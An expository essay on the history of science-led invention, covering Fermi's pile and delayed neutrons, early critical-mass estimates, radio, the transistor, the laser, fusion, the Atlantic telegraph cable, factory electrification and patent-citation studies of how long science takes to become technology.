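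Fermi measured a doubling time of about a minute. The reaction grew so slowly because a few neutrons arrive late. Most are *prompt neutrons*, which appear almost at the instant of fission. About 0.65 per cent of those from uranium-235 are *delayed neutrons*, which the fragments emit as they decay, typically seconds later. Counting only the prompt neutrons, the pile's multiplication factor was

1.0006 × 0.9935 ≈ 0.994

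Prompt neutrons alone would have died out, since each generation would have been 0.6 per cent smaller than the one before. The reaction needed the delayed neutrons to grow, so their delay limited how fast it could grow.

Nave estimates the effect by averaging the generation times of prompt and delayed neutrons. If the delayed neutrons take 14 seconds on average, the mean generation lasts 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 14, or about 0.092 seconds, and 1,155 generations take about 106 seconds. This is somewhat longer than the minute Fermi observed, partly because the slowest neutrons in a growing reaction come from an earlier, smaller generation and so have less effect than a simple average implies.

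The physicists knew about delayed neutrons before they started the pile. In a report of May 1942, which Smyth reprints, Snell, Nedzel and Ibser described bombarding uranium oxide with neutrons from a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. They then switched off the beam and filmed the counters as the last neutrons arrived. They found that about 1 per cent were late, somewhat above the modern figure, and that the slowest group had a half-life of 57 seconds. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) lists a lecture by Fermi on their effect on 7 October, eight weeks before the pile ran. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago project, relied on the margin of control that delayed neutrons gave when he allowed the experiment in a large city.

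The pile was as easy to control as they had hoped. With a strip one centimetre from its critical position, the output took about four hours to double. An operator could hold the output steady by moving the strip a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. The first run reached half a watt. Ten days later the group raised the output to about 200 watts and stopped there, because the pile had no shielding and more radiation would have endangered people nearby.

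The calculation also showed that control would become much harder at a k of about 1.0065, because the reaction could then continue on prompt neutrons alone, without waiting for the delayed ones. The pile had gone less than a tenth of the way from a k of 1 to this threshold. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) explains that a nuclear weapon has to operate beyond it.

### A bomb calculated from uncertain numbers

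Designing a bomb meant finding the *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, calculated 0.6 kilograms for uranium-235. The correct figure for a bare sphere is 46 kilograms. Peierls's formula was sound, but according to Chadwick the two men assumed that a fast neutron was about eight times as likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus as it really is. In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee, which the government set up to study the idea, estimated 10 kilograms and thought a bomb might be ready in about two years, as *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) recounts.

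The first question was whether an aircraft could carry such a bomb, and it could whether the bomb needed 0.6 kilograms of uranium or 46. A US National Academy of Sciences committee called the explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". Smyth records that by the end of 1941, almost a year before anyone had produced a chain reaction, scientists generally thought a bomb very likely to work. But for the people who had to produce the uranium, a nearly eightyfold error was enormous. Estimates of the critical mass kept rising and falling during the project, and the mood at the Los Alamos laboratory changed with them.

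The physicists at Los Alamos measured the key quantities, many of which were uncertain by 25 to 50 per cent or more at the start. By 1945 they had reduced the uncertainty to less than 5 to 10 per cent in many cases. They had to work with tiny samples because large pieces of enriched uranium and plutonium arrived only in the last months. Chadwick says they based most of the design of both bombs on these measurements. He also says the laboratory's first estimates of critical mass were close to the final ones partly by luck, because several errors cancelled out.

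The uranium bomb used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, and the designers were confident enough to use it in war without a full test. They had hoped to use a gun for plutonium too, but in 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors emitted so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start before the pieces met. They turned to *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of plutonium from all sides. This was much harder to calculate, and they tested it in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Even with good theory, some later nuclear tests produced far larger explosions than their designers expected.

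The New Mexico test came six years and seven months after Hahn and Strassmann found barium. Bohr and Wheeler completed their theory within the first year, and most of the remaining time went into measurement, purification and building factories. The first nuclear plant to supply a public grid opened later, in 1954, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union.

### What radio, the transistor and the laser still lacked

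James Clerk Maxwell's theory of 1865 implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through space as waves, at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced and measured such waves in his laboratory between 1886 and 1888, but could detect them only as faint sparks a few metres away. Nobody yet had a practical way to send and detect signals over long distances. In 1890 Édouard Branly showed that metal filings in a glass tube conduct electricity much better after a spark nearby, although nobody could properly explain why. Guglielmo Marconi began his experiments in 1895. By trial and error, he improved the tube, raised his aerials and connected his equipment to the ground, extending the range from metres to miles.

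Physicists had reason to think that radio could not cross an ocean, since the waves would travel in straight lines and not follow the Earth's curve. Marconi tried anyway, and in December 1901 he reported hearing a signal in Newfoundland from a transmitter in Cornwall. The next year Oliver Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly separately suggested that a conducting layer high in the atmosphere was bending the waves back. Maxwell's equations were right, but physicists had applied them to an atmosphere they did not know well enough.

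The transistor depended on *band theory*, which physicists developed around 1930. According to this theory, electrons in a crystal can have only energies within certain ranges, called bands. In a *semiconductor* such as germanium, the gap between a full band and an empty one is small enough for heat or a few impurities to make the crystal conduct. In 1945 William Shockley of Bell Laboratories calculated that an electric field should change the current through a thin layer of semiconductor enough to make an amplifier, but when his colleagues tried it, the field had almost no effect.

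John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. He and Walter Brattain investigated the surface, and in December 1947 they made a working amplifier by pressing two gold contacts against a piece of germanium. The amplifier did not work as Shockley had planned, but his calculation helped them find it, because they knew how large the missing effect should have been and had to look for a cause. Someone working only by trial and error might have concluded from the earlier failure that semiconductors make poor amplifiers.

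The next obstacle was the material. Wartime radar research had already produced purer germanium, but manufacturers now needed large, regular crystals with carefully controlled impurities. Shockley worked out a sturdier design, the junction transistor, within weeks of the first device, but Bell Laboratories did not announce a good working version until 1951.

The laser took much longer. In 1917 Albert Einstein described *stimulated emission*, in which light passing an atom with surplus energy makes the atom emit more light of the same wavelength in the same direction. If enough atoms have surplus energy, the light grows stronger as it travels. Charles Townes's group used the effect to amplify microwaves in 1954, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, 43 years after Einstein's paper.

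The historian Joan Bromberg, in *The Laser in America* (1991), attributes much of the delay to a division between two fields. Physicists knew about stimulated emission, but few knew how electrical engineers used *feedback*, which returns part of an amplifier's output to its input and so keeps it oscillating, and the engineers knew little about quantum physics. A laser needs both, because its atoms amplify light by stimulated emission and its mirrors provide feedback by sending the light back through them. Radar work during the Second World War brought the two groups together, and Townes had designed radar systems. Bromberg's explanation is convincing, although weak demand may also have played a part, since few people before the war had any obvious use for such a device.

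Unlike Frisch and Peierls, Maiman had to correct a wrong number. Other researchers had dismissed ruby as a laser material because, according to a published measurement, it turned only about 1 per cent of the light it absorbed into useful emission. Maiman measured it again, found the true figure was far higher, and used ruby in his laser.

### Fusion power

Fusion power shows how long a bottleneck can last after physicists understand the basic reaction. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, and by the end of the 1930s physicists understood in outline how it powers the Sun. In 1952 the United States used it in a hydrogen bomb. A few years later the British engineer John Lawson worked out that the fuel in a power station would have to be hot enough, dense enough and able to hold its heat long enough for fusion to replace the energy the fuel loses. The easiest fuel to use, a mixture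 of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, has to be hotter than 100 million degrees in most designs.

Lawson's conditions rule out many proposals, but they do not specify how to keep the heat in. In reactors that use magnets to hold the fuel, turbulence carries heat out faster than early researchers expected. The designers of ITER, a large international reactor under construction in France, could not calculate this loss reliably from first principles. They relied partly on a formula fitted to results from earlier machines, much as a designer without a theory would.

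In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a small capsule of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity supply. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed to begin operating with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Private companies have promised power sooner, but nobody has yet sold electricity from a fusion plant. A plant will need to produce more electricity than it consumes, have walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, make its own tritium, and sell power at a price customers will pay. Like the builders of the Josephson computer, fusion engineers understand the central process much better than the whole machine.

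### When science helps an inventor

These famous cases may give too favourable an impression of science, because historians chose them for their success or importance. In *Science as a map in technological search*, Fleming and Sorenson (2004) looked for a more general pattern in US patents. They treated invention as a search for useful combinations of parts, and argued that science directs inventors towards promising combinations and away from hopeless ones, and gives them a reason to continue after failures. They took a patent's references to scientific publications as a sign that the inventor had used science, and later citations by other patents as a sign that the invention was useful.

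Science helped much more when an invention's parts were *tightly coupled*, meaning that a change to one affects how well the others work, than when they were more independent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares tightly coupled inventions to craggy peaks and modular improvements to gentler hills, where a company has less need for science as a map.

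The Chicago pile fits this pattern well. The best spacing for the uranium depended on the size of the lumps, and the necessary size of the pile depended on both, as well as on the purity of the graphite. Trying one change at a time would have been slow, and the builders couldn't have judged their progress by whether a chain reaction started, because none would until they had nearly everything right. But Fermi could measure k in a small stack and see that 0.918 was better than 0.87, even though neither was high enough to sustain a chain reaction.

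The patent evidence is limited because a reference to a scientific paper does not prove that the inventor used it, and companies that follow research closely may also have better engineers or more money. Citations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Patents contain little information about the downsides of persistence. Confidence in theory helped Fermi's group continue after two failed stacks, but it has also kept fusion researchers working for more than seventy years without a commercial power station.

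## Electrification: science and commerce by turns

Fermi's group designed their pile around a theory they trusted. The company that laid the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic also had a good theory available but put a man who rejected it in charge of its electrical work. For the rest of the nineteenth century, some of the physics behind electrification was ready before anyone needed it, and some arrived only after engineers had been selling the equipment for years.

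### The Atlantic cable

Telegraph companies were sending paid messages over land by the 1840s, and in 1851 a cable began carrying them under the English Channel. On longer cables, operators noticed that a sharp pulse arrived late and blurred, and that dots sent too quickly ran together. Michael Faraday explained in 1854 that the copper wire and the water around it, separated by insulation, store electric charge, so each pulse has to charge the cable before much current emerges.

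Within a year William Thomson, one of the founders of thermodynamics, had turned this explanation into a calculation. The delay depends on the cable's total resistance, which limits how fast charge flows in, multiplied by its total *capacitance*, the amount of charge it stores at a given voltage. If r and c are the resistance and capacitance of one mile of cable and L is its length in miles, then

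delay ∝ (r × L) × (c × L) = r × c × L²

A 2,000-mile cable has twice the resistance and twice the capacitance of a 1,000-mile cable of the same design. The two multiply, so the delay is four times as long and an operator can send only a quarter as many words a minute. Engineers called this the law of squares.

Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, challenged the law in 1855. He had timed signals through real cables and found that the delay grew much more slowly than the square of the length. The next year he called the law "a fiction of the schools". CIAL's *Cable length and speed of transmission* quotes a passage from the historian Bern Dibner saying that Thomson thought Whitehouse's account good but his conclusions fallacious.

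The disagreement mattered because nobody had a 2,000-mile submarine cable to test. If a signal takes 0.1 seconds to travel 500 miles, it will take 0.4 seconds to travel 2,000 miles if the delay is proportional to length, but 1.6 seconds under the law of squares. Smeaton and the Wrights had succeeded by trial because they measured the right things. According to Linda Hall Library's *E. O. Wildman Whitehouse*, Whitehouse used his own instrument and avoided standard electrical quantities such as resistance, so it was not clear what he was measuring.

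Thomson and Whitehouse also wanted different cables. According to PBS, Whitehouse and Samuel Morse, the American telegraph inventor, thought the wire should be as thin as possible. Under Thomson's formula, a thinner wire lengthens the delay even though it stores less charge. Halving the wire's diameter quadruples its resistance. If the outside of the insulation stays the same size, the capacitance of a cable like the one the company laid falls by only about 30 per cent, so the delay nearly triples (4 × 0.7 = 2.8). Thomson recommended a thick wire, heavy insulation and very small currents, according to the Copper Development Association's *The Atlantic Cable*. To detect such currents, he invented the mirror galvanometer, in which a weak current turns a tiny mirror and so moves a spot of light.

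Whitehouse became the company's electrician, while Thomson was one of eighteen directors and had no special powers. The company had ordered a cable with a thin core of only 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile before Thomson could influence the design. In 1857 he tested samples of the copper and found that some conducted far better than others. He knew from his theory that resistance mattered, but he had to measure the wire to discover that manufacturers were supplying bad copper.

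In May 1858 Scientific American's *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable* reported that the electricians were seriously worried about the delay, and that even a successfully laid cable might remain "the most gigantic electrical experiment ever made". That summer two ships spliced their halves of the cable in mid-ocean, steamed apart, and landed the ends in Ireland and Newfoundland on 5 August. Whitehouse drove the cable with large induction coils that produced about 2,000 volts. His receiver worked badly, and operators relied on Thomson's galvanometer. A 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria took about 16 hours to send.

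*Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* recounts that the directors dismissed Whitehouse less than two weeks after the first messages and sent Thomson to take over. Company officials called Whitehouse a fool, a fraud or both. The cable stopped working in September, after about a month of intermittent service.

The British government and the company set up a joint inquiry, which became more urgent when a government-backed cable through the Red Sea to India also failed. The committee reported in 1861 that better preparation and testing could have prevented most such failures. The Atlantic cable already had faults before it was laid. Its insulation was gutta-percha, a natural latex that softens in heat, and in places the copper had shifted off centre. Whitehouse's high voltages probably made these faults worse.

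The failure is therefore poor evidence for the law of squares, although people often tell the story as a victory for theory over practice. The law explains why even a sound cable of that design would have been slow, but not why this one stopped working after a month.

The success of 1866 is better evidence. That year the steamship Great Eastern laid a cable with 300 pounds of copper per nautical mile, compared with 107 in the earlier cable, which cut the resistance to about 36 per cent. The capacitance rose by roughly a fifth because the insulation did not thicken in proportion. By Thomson's formula, the delay over the same distance should have fallen to 0.36 × 1.2, or about 43 per cent. The makers also tested the core under water as they produced it. The new line carried about eight words a minute from the start, many times the rate of 1858. Thomson's formula accounts for roughly a doubling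 of speed, and most of the remaining gain came from sound insulation and better instruments. Soon afterwards the engineer Latimer Clark sent a signal across the Atlantic and back using a battery he had made in a silver thimble.

Theory was little help with the work at sea. In 1865 the Great Eastern's first cable snapped and sank in mid-ocean, and the crew had to learn how to hook a cable lying more than two miles down. They recovered it in 1866 and completed it as a second line.

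Companies were selling messages through short submarine cables before anyone could calculate the delay, so submarine telegraphy as a whole was deployment-first. The ocean cable came three years after Thomson's law, which makes it theory-first, but the law was of little use to the company while its chief electrician did not believe it.

### Faraday's coil and Edison's station

Faraday had discovered the basis of electric power in 1831, when he moved a magnet through a coil of wire and a current flowed. Physicists later formulated the law that the voltage in a circuit is proportional to how quickly the magnetism passing through it changes. Within a few years of the discovery, instrument makers were building hand-cranked generators, and from the late 1850s larger ones powered a few lighthouses. Their builders knew from Faraday's work that stronger magnets and faster rotation would raise the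 voltage, but they did not know how to arrange the iron and copper to get the most power from a machine of a given size and cost.

Inventors improved the early generators by building and testing. The steel magnets were weak and lost their strength, so in 1866 and 1867 several inventors, including Werner Siemens and Charles Wheatstone, showed how a generator could power its own electromagnets, a design that engineers called a *dynamo*. A little magnetism left in the iron produces a small current, which strengthens the magnet and so produces more current. Around 1870 Zénobe Gramme, in Paris, wound a dynamo's coils on an iron ring and obtained a much steadier current, which made the machine worth selling. In 1873 exhibitors in Vienna used one dynamo to run another as a motor. The translation lag from Faraday's discovery to a good commercial generator was about forty years.

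Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York in September 1882 and sold electricity to nearby offices for lighting. He needed to know how much copper the street mains would take. The laws of Ohm and Joule, both about forty years old or older, were enough for that calculation. A lamp that uses 100 watts can have a resistance of 1 ohm and draw 10 amperes, or a resistance of 100 ohms and draw 1 ampere, since

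power = current² × resistance = 10² × 1 = 1² × 100

The heat wasted in a supply wire also rises with the square of the current. The low-resistance lamp therefore wastes 100 times as much heat in the same wire, and needs 100 times as much copper to reduce the loss to the same level. Edison and Francis Upton, the physicist who did much of Edison's mathematics, concluded that their system needed a high-resistance lamp, although most earlier inventors had used thick, low-resistance carbon rods.

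Edison could calculate the resistance and voltage he wanted for his lamp, but not which material would glow for hundreds of hours without breaking. His staff carbonised thread, paper and thousands of plant fibres before choosing bamboo in 1880. He also had to work out most of the design of his dynamos by trial and error.

### Theories for machines already on sale

Edison's dynamos had long, thin magnets because he believed longer magnets were stronger. John Hopkinson, an English engineer and mathematician who advised Edison's company in Britain, made them short and thick in 1883 and got roughly twice the output from a machine of similar size. In 1886 he and his brother Edward published a method for calculating such improvements in advance.

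They treated magnetism as something that flows round a *magnetic circuit*, much as current flows round an electrical one:

magnetic flux = (current × number of turns in the coil) ÷ reluctance

*Reluctance* is a part's opposition to magnetism. It increases with the part's length and decreases as its cross-section or *permeability*, a measure of how easily the material becomes magnetic, increases. Suppose the magnetic path through a dynamo is a metre of iron and a centimetre of air, with the same cross-section throughout, and the iron's permeability is 1,000 times that of air. The air opposes the magnetism as much as 10 metres of iron would, so it accounts for ten elevenths of the total reluctance. A designer can therefore see that narrowing the gap will help more than finding better iron.

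Iron becomes harder to magnetise further as it approaches saturation, so its permeability has no single value. The Hopkinsons measured this behaviour rather than trying to derive it from physics, then calculated the coil current that each part of the magnetic path required and added the results. Their predictions of a dynamo's voltage agreed well with tests of real machines. Their theory came four years after Pearl Street opened and about fifteen years after Gramme's first dynamos.

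Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, went on sale before engineers had a convenient way to calculate with it. A *transformer* can easily raise or lower its voltage, and high voltage greatly reduces the loss in long wires. George Westinghouse's company began selling alternating current for lighting in 1886. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor to 1888 and its first sale by Westinghouse to 1892. In between, engineers found that the motor worked poorly at the frequency already used for lighting and developed a new system around a lower one.

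Charles Steinmetz, a German mathematician who had emigrated to the United States, supplied two of the missing methods. Each time alternating current reverses the magnetism in a piece of iron, some energy is lost as heat. In 1892 Steinmetz showed that this loss rises with roughly the 1.6th power of the peak magnetism, so doubling the magnetism about triples the loss. He obtained the exponent by fitting a curve to measurements, as fusion engineers later did for heat loss. Other engineers found that the exponent varied with the type of steel.

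His second method, which he presented in 1893, rested on firmer theory. In an alternating-current circuit, a coil opposes changes in current, so the current peaks later than the voltage. Engineers had to solve differential equations to work out the result. Steinmetz replaced these with algebra by using *complex numbers*, which have two components. One component represents ordinary resistance and the other represents the coil's opposition, or *reactance*. If a motor has a resistance of 3 ohms and a reactance of 4, the two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

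impedance = √(3² + 4²) = 5 ohms

At 100 volts the motor draws 100/5, or 20 amperes. Someone who added the 3 ohms of resistance to the 4 ohms of reactance would expect about 14 amperes and might install wires that were too thin. The motor uses 20² × 3, or 1,200 watts, although multiplying volts by amperes gives 2,000. Maxwell's equations already implied these results, but few working engineers could have derived them. With Steinmetz's method, they could calculate an alternating-current network almost as easily as a direct-current one.

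### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most steam-powered factories, a single engine drove every machine. It turned *line shafts*, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when most machines were idle, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The holes where belts passed between floors also helped fires spread.

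Manufacturers first used electricity to turn the same shafts. One motor in the basement of a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The change paid best in small workshops, because small steam engines were wasteful. Devine reports in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that a steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could burn as little as 1.5 pounds. Large factories had less reason to change unless they could get cheap power from a river some distance away.

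In *group drive*, several motors each turned a short shaft that powered one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting by 1892. Managers could stop the shafts in one department without stopping the rest, and could put departments in wings that a long shaft would not easily have reached. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent.

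*Unit drive* put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while a shared motor had to meet only the group's average demand plus a margin. Most engineers in the 1890s therefore advised against unit drive except for the largest machines.

They were right that the savings in power did not justify the expense. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5 and 3 per cent of a factory's production costs, so even at the top of that range, a 25 per cent saving would have lowered total costs by only 0.75 per cent. But manufacturers who tried electric drive also reported higher output. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports of increases of 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The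 reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings and are probably on the high side, but even a quarter of that gain would have been worth far more than the savings in power.

Without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could move heavy pieces through space that belts had filled. Factories were brighter and cleaner, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a motor failure stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

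### Why the gains waited

The table uses Devine's figures for horsepower and productivity in American manufacturing. Electric share is the proportion of all power for driving machinery that electric motors supplied.

| Year | Electric share | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 167 | 59 |
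| 1919 | 53.1% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 the electric share rose from about 5 per cent to 53 per cent, but manufacturing output per hour grew no faster than before. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 per cent. David and Wright (2003) estimate in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that its trend growth rose from 1.5 per cent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 per cent in 1919–1929.

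The economist Paul David used this delay to explain why productivity was growing slowly in the late 1980s even though companies had bought many computers. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory drive in 1899, almost two decades after Edison's first station, and took about two more decades to reach half. An observer in 1900 could have dismissed electricity as a disappointment, just as sceptics were dismissing computers.

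David treated both as *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries can use, which keep improving, and which deliver their full benefits only when users make further inventions and reorganise their work. Using them successfully therefore requires new buildings, skills, forms of organisation and regulations. David (2000) says in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that putting these in place usually takes decades. Economists now often apply the argument to AI, but David was more cautious about such comparisons than many who cite him. David (1989) warned that the analogy between computers and dynamos "has many limitations when literally interpreted".

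Existing factories caused much of the delay. David and Wright argue that it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked. Suppose an old steam-powered factory can make an item for $100 in wages, materials and fuel, while a new electric one needs $90 plus $15 to pay for the building and machines. The owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so he will keep making the item for $100 rather than build a new factory and make it for $105. Someone who has no factory will choose electricity, because each item would cost $105 in a new electric factory and $115 in a new steam-powered one. Electric layouts therefore spread mainly through new construction. Many older factories added motors to their existing shafts, and some kept using line shafts until the 1960s.

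Manufacturers also needed a cheap and reliable supply. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36 per cent in 1909 to 57 per cent in 1919. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper per unit of output, and utilities combined small local systems into regional networks. According to David and Wright, real electricity prices fell substantially only after 1914–17. They attribute this partly to political changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns and made it easier to raise capital.

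The machines were another obstacle. In 1901 toolmakers still designed most of them to run from a belt, so a factory that fitted motors to its existing tools gained little in control or performance. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models for individual motors. The engineer F. B. Duncan wanted machines completely redesigned for motors alone, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend.

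People also needed time to learn how to use the equipment. Utilities found that installing motors did not automatically raise output. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and provided free engineering help. Its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to sell customers a complete system, which included the reorganisation as well as the electricity.

### How much of the surge came from electricity

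David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. European immigration stopped during the First World War, and Congress restricted it sharply in the early 1920s. Relative to general prices, industrial wages rose to between 50 and 70 per cent above their level a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, kept workers longer and had more reason to save labour. Investment was also high in the 1920s, so companies were building the new factories in which electricity was most useful.

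Others put more weight on management or business conditions. Devine cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who linked the improvement after the war to large companies that coordinated production through salaried managers. In the early 1920s, Ford cut the time from ore at the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. In a 2023 passage quoted on Cafe Hayek, Richard Langlois argues that America's tolerance for creative destruction explains the growth better than electricity or the car does, because the growth was spread so widely across industries.

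David and Wright draw the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, which they take as a sign of a common cause, such as electric power. The breadth of the acceleration cannot settle the question, because both causes would have reached every industry. But they also find that output per unit of capital rose most where electrification went furthest, and that this relationship strengthened during the 1920s. That favours electricity, although industries building new factories would have become both more electrified and better organised in other ways.

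Data on the type of drive would be better evidence, but nobody collected statistics on how many factories used shafts, groups or individual motors. Devine uses engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities to infer that unit drive became the most common form only after the war. His explanation is still an inference, but it fits the timing well. The share of motors had been rising for twenty years without a surge in productivity, so a change in how manufacturers used them is more plausible than an increase in their number.

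### Whether engineers were waiting for theory

A lack of theory probably slowed electrification in its early decades. Hopkinson's improvements to Edison's dynamo suggest that builders had been wasting a lot of iron and copper, and better calculations in the 1870s might have made electric power cheaper sooner.

A lack of theory probably doesn't explain why factories were slow to benefit from electricity after 1893. By then engineers had the Hopkinsons' magnetic circuit, Steinmetz's algebra and a commercial alternating-current motor. Yet the electric share of factory power was still under 5 per cent six years later, and the surge in productivity was more than a quarter of a century away. If a lack of theory had been holding factories back, progress should have quickened soon after the theory arrived. The delay fits better with the cost of electricity, the survival of old factories and the slow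 redesign of machines and layouts.

The speed of Tesla's type of motor depends on the frequency of the current, and early users could not vary the speed without seriously impairing the motor's performance. Many machine tools needed several speeds, so factories often kept direct current. Engineers understood the cause of the problem but lacked a practical device for changing the frequency. The problem became less important as manufacturers bought specialised machines that needed a narrower range of speeds.

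An electrical engineer could calculate how much power a motor would save, but manufacturers had no theory for predicting how much more a factory would produce if its owner rearranged the machines. Crocker had to collect reports from people who had already done it. Engineers argued about group drive and unit drive at technical meetings from the 1890s on. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric still thought it difficult to say which was better without knowing all the conditions in a particular factory.

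## How long the steps take, and whether the order changes them

Forty-three years passed between Einstein's paper on stimulated emission and the first laser, but only four between the discovery of fission and the Chicago pile. People can therefore choose examples to show that science leads to technology quickly or slowly. Economists have tried to avoid this bias by measuring lags over thousands or even millions of inventions, often using patents because they are dated and cite earlier work.

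### From a paper to a patent

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones carried out one of the largest of these studies, *The Dual Frontier* (2017). They traced citations among nearly 5 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2013. For each patent, they looked for the shortest chain of citations leading back to a paper. A patent that cites a paper directly is at distance 1, one that cites such a patent is at distance 2, and so on. They found a chain for 61 per cent of the patents. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 per cent were connected to a later patent by such a chain.

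Patent applications came an average of about six years after the papers they cited directly, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017). When the link was indirect, the gap was typically no more than 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries become useful in a couple of decades, not in 50 or 100 years.

The method favours short lags. The papers start in 1945, so they exclude Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves and Einstein's 1917 paper. The shortest chain may also miss the science that mattered most. A link to a paper does not make an invention theory-first, because the paper may only report an effect that nobody can yet explain.

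The lag looks even shorter when a study covers only recent research. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) describes a European Research Council study of 6,671 projects funded between 2007 and 2016. Patent applications had already cited work from 40 per cent of them, after an average of 3.7 years. But even the oldest of these papers had been in print for only about 15 years, so a discovery that takes 20 years to be used could not yet affect the average. The figure will probably rise as the papers age.

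Studies also use different kinds of average. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used the most frequent lag instead of the mean. If five citations arrive after 3, 3, 3, 10 and 31 years, the most frequent lag is 3 years but the mean is 10. The study found that scientific results took about three years to pass between universities, or between universities and companies. Between companies, science took 3.3 years and technology 4.8. The study measured the lag for science from one paper to another, so it shows how fast news of a result travels, which is only the first step in making something from it.

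*Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) compared patents for clean energy production with patents for "dirty" production, such as from fossil fuels. For clean energy, the average time from a paper to a patent application citing it rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight in the most recent decade studied, when the average for dirty energy was about 11. Clean-energy patents were also about twice as likely to cite any scientific literature, so the technologies that depended more on science were also using more recent research.

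It is less clear that translation has slowed down. Only 2.8 per cent of the patents cited a paper that Perrons and colleagues could trace. They think patents now cite more papers partly because old literature has become easier to search. Easier searching could also raise the average age of the cited papers. Their main figures also count every pair of patent and paper equally, which gives more weight to patents that cite many papers. If one patent cites one 2-year-old paper and another cites four 12-year-old papers, the average age is 10 years over the five pairs but 7 years over the two patents.

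Citations are an incomplete record of what inventors used. In surveys by Robert Tijssen (2002) and by Julie Callaert and colleagues (2014), between 30 and 65 per cent of the patents that inventors said relied on scientific research cited no scientific papers. Patents can also cite papers that the inventors did not use, because citations help to establish in law what is new about an invention, and patent examiners add papers that the inventor may never have read.

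### From a finding to a product and beyond

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed companies instead of using citations. In a study published in 1991, executives at 76 large American firms estimated that about 11 per cent of the products and 9 per cent of the processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed without substantial delay if recent academic research had not been done. The average time from the research to the first commercial introduction was about seven years, and about six in a later survey covering 1986 to 1994.

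Mansfield defined "recent" research as work done within 15 years of the product's introduction, so his average could not include a longer lag. A company that built a product on physics from the 1930s would have reported no dependence on recent research. His figures are a good guide to how quickly companies use new academic work when they use it within 15 years, but not to how long the slower cases take.

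James Adams found a much longer lag in 1990. He estimated the scientific knowledge available to each of 18 American manufacturing industries by counting papers in each field, giving more weight to fields whose scientists the industry employed. He then compared these estimates with the industries' productivity between 1953 and 1980. Science took roughly 20 years to affect productivity when an industry used it directly, and roughly 30 years when it came through other industries.

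Mansfield's seven years and Adams's 20 are compatible, because Mansfield measured the lag to the first sale and Adams measured the lag to a change in a whole industry's output. Electric motors had a similar delay between their first sale and the surge in factory productivity. Adams's estimate is less direct, however. Stocks of knowledge and productivity both change slowly and tend to move together for many reasons, so it is hard to tell a lag of 20 years from one of 15 or 25.

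*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers the adoption of 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented. The delay was more than a century for steamships and motor ships, but less than 20 years for personal computers. Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date of adoption from the shape of the later growth in use.

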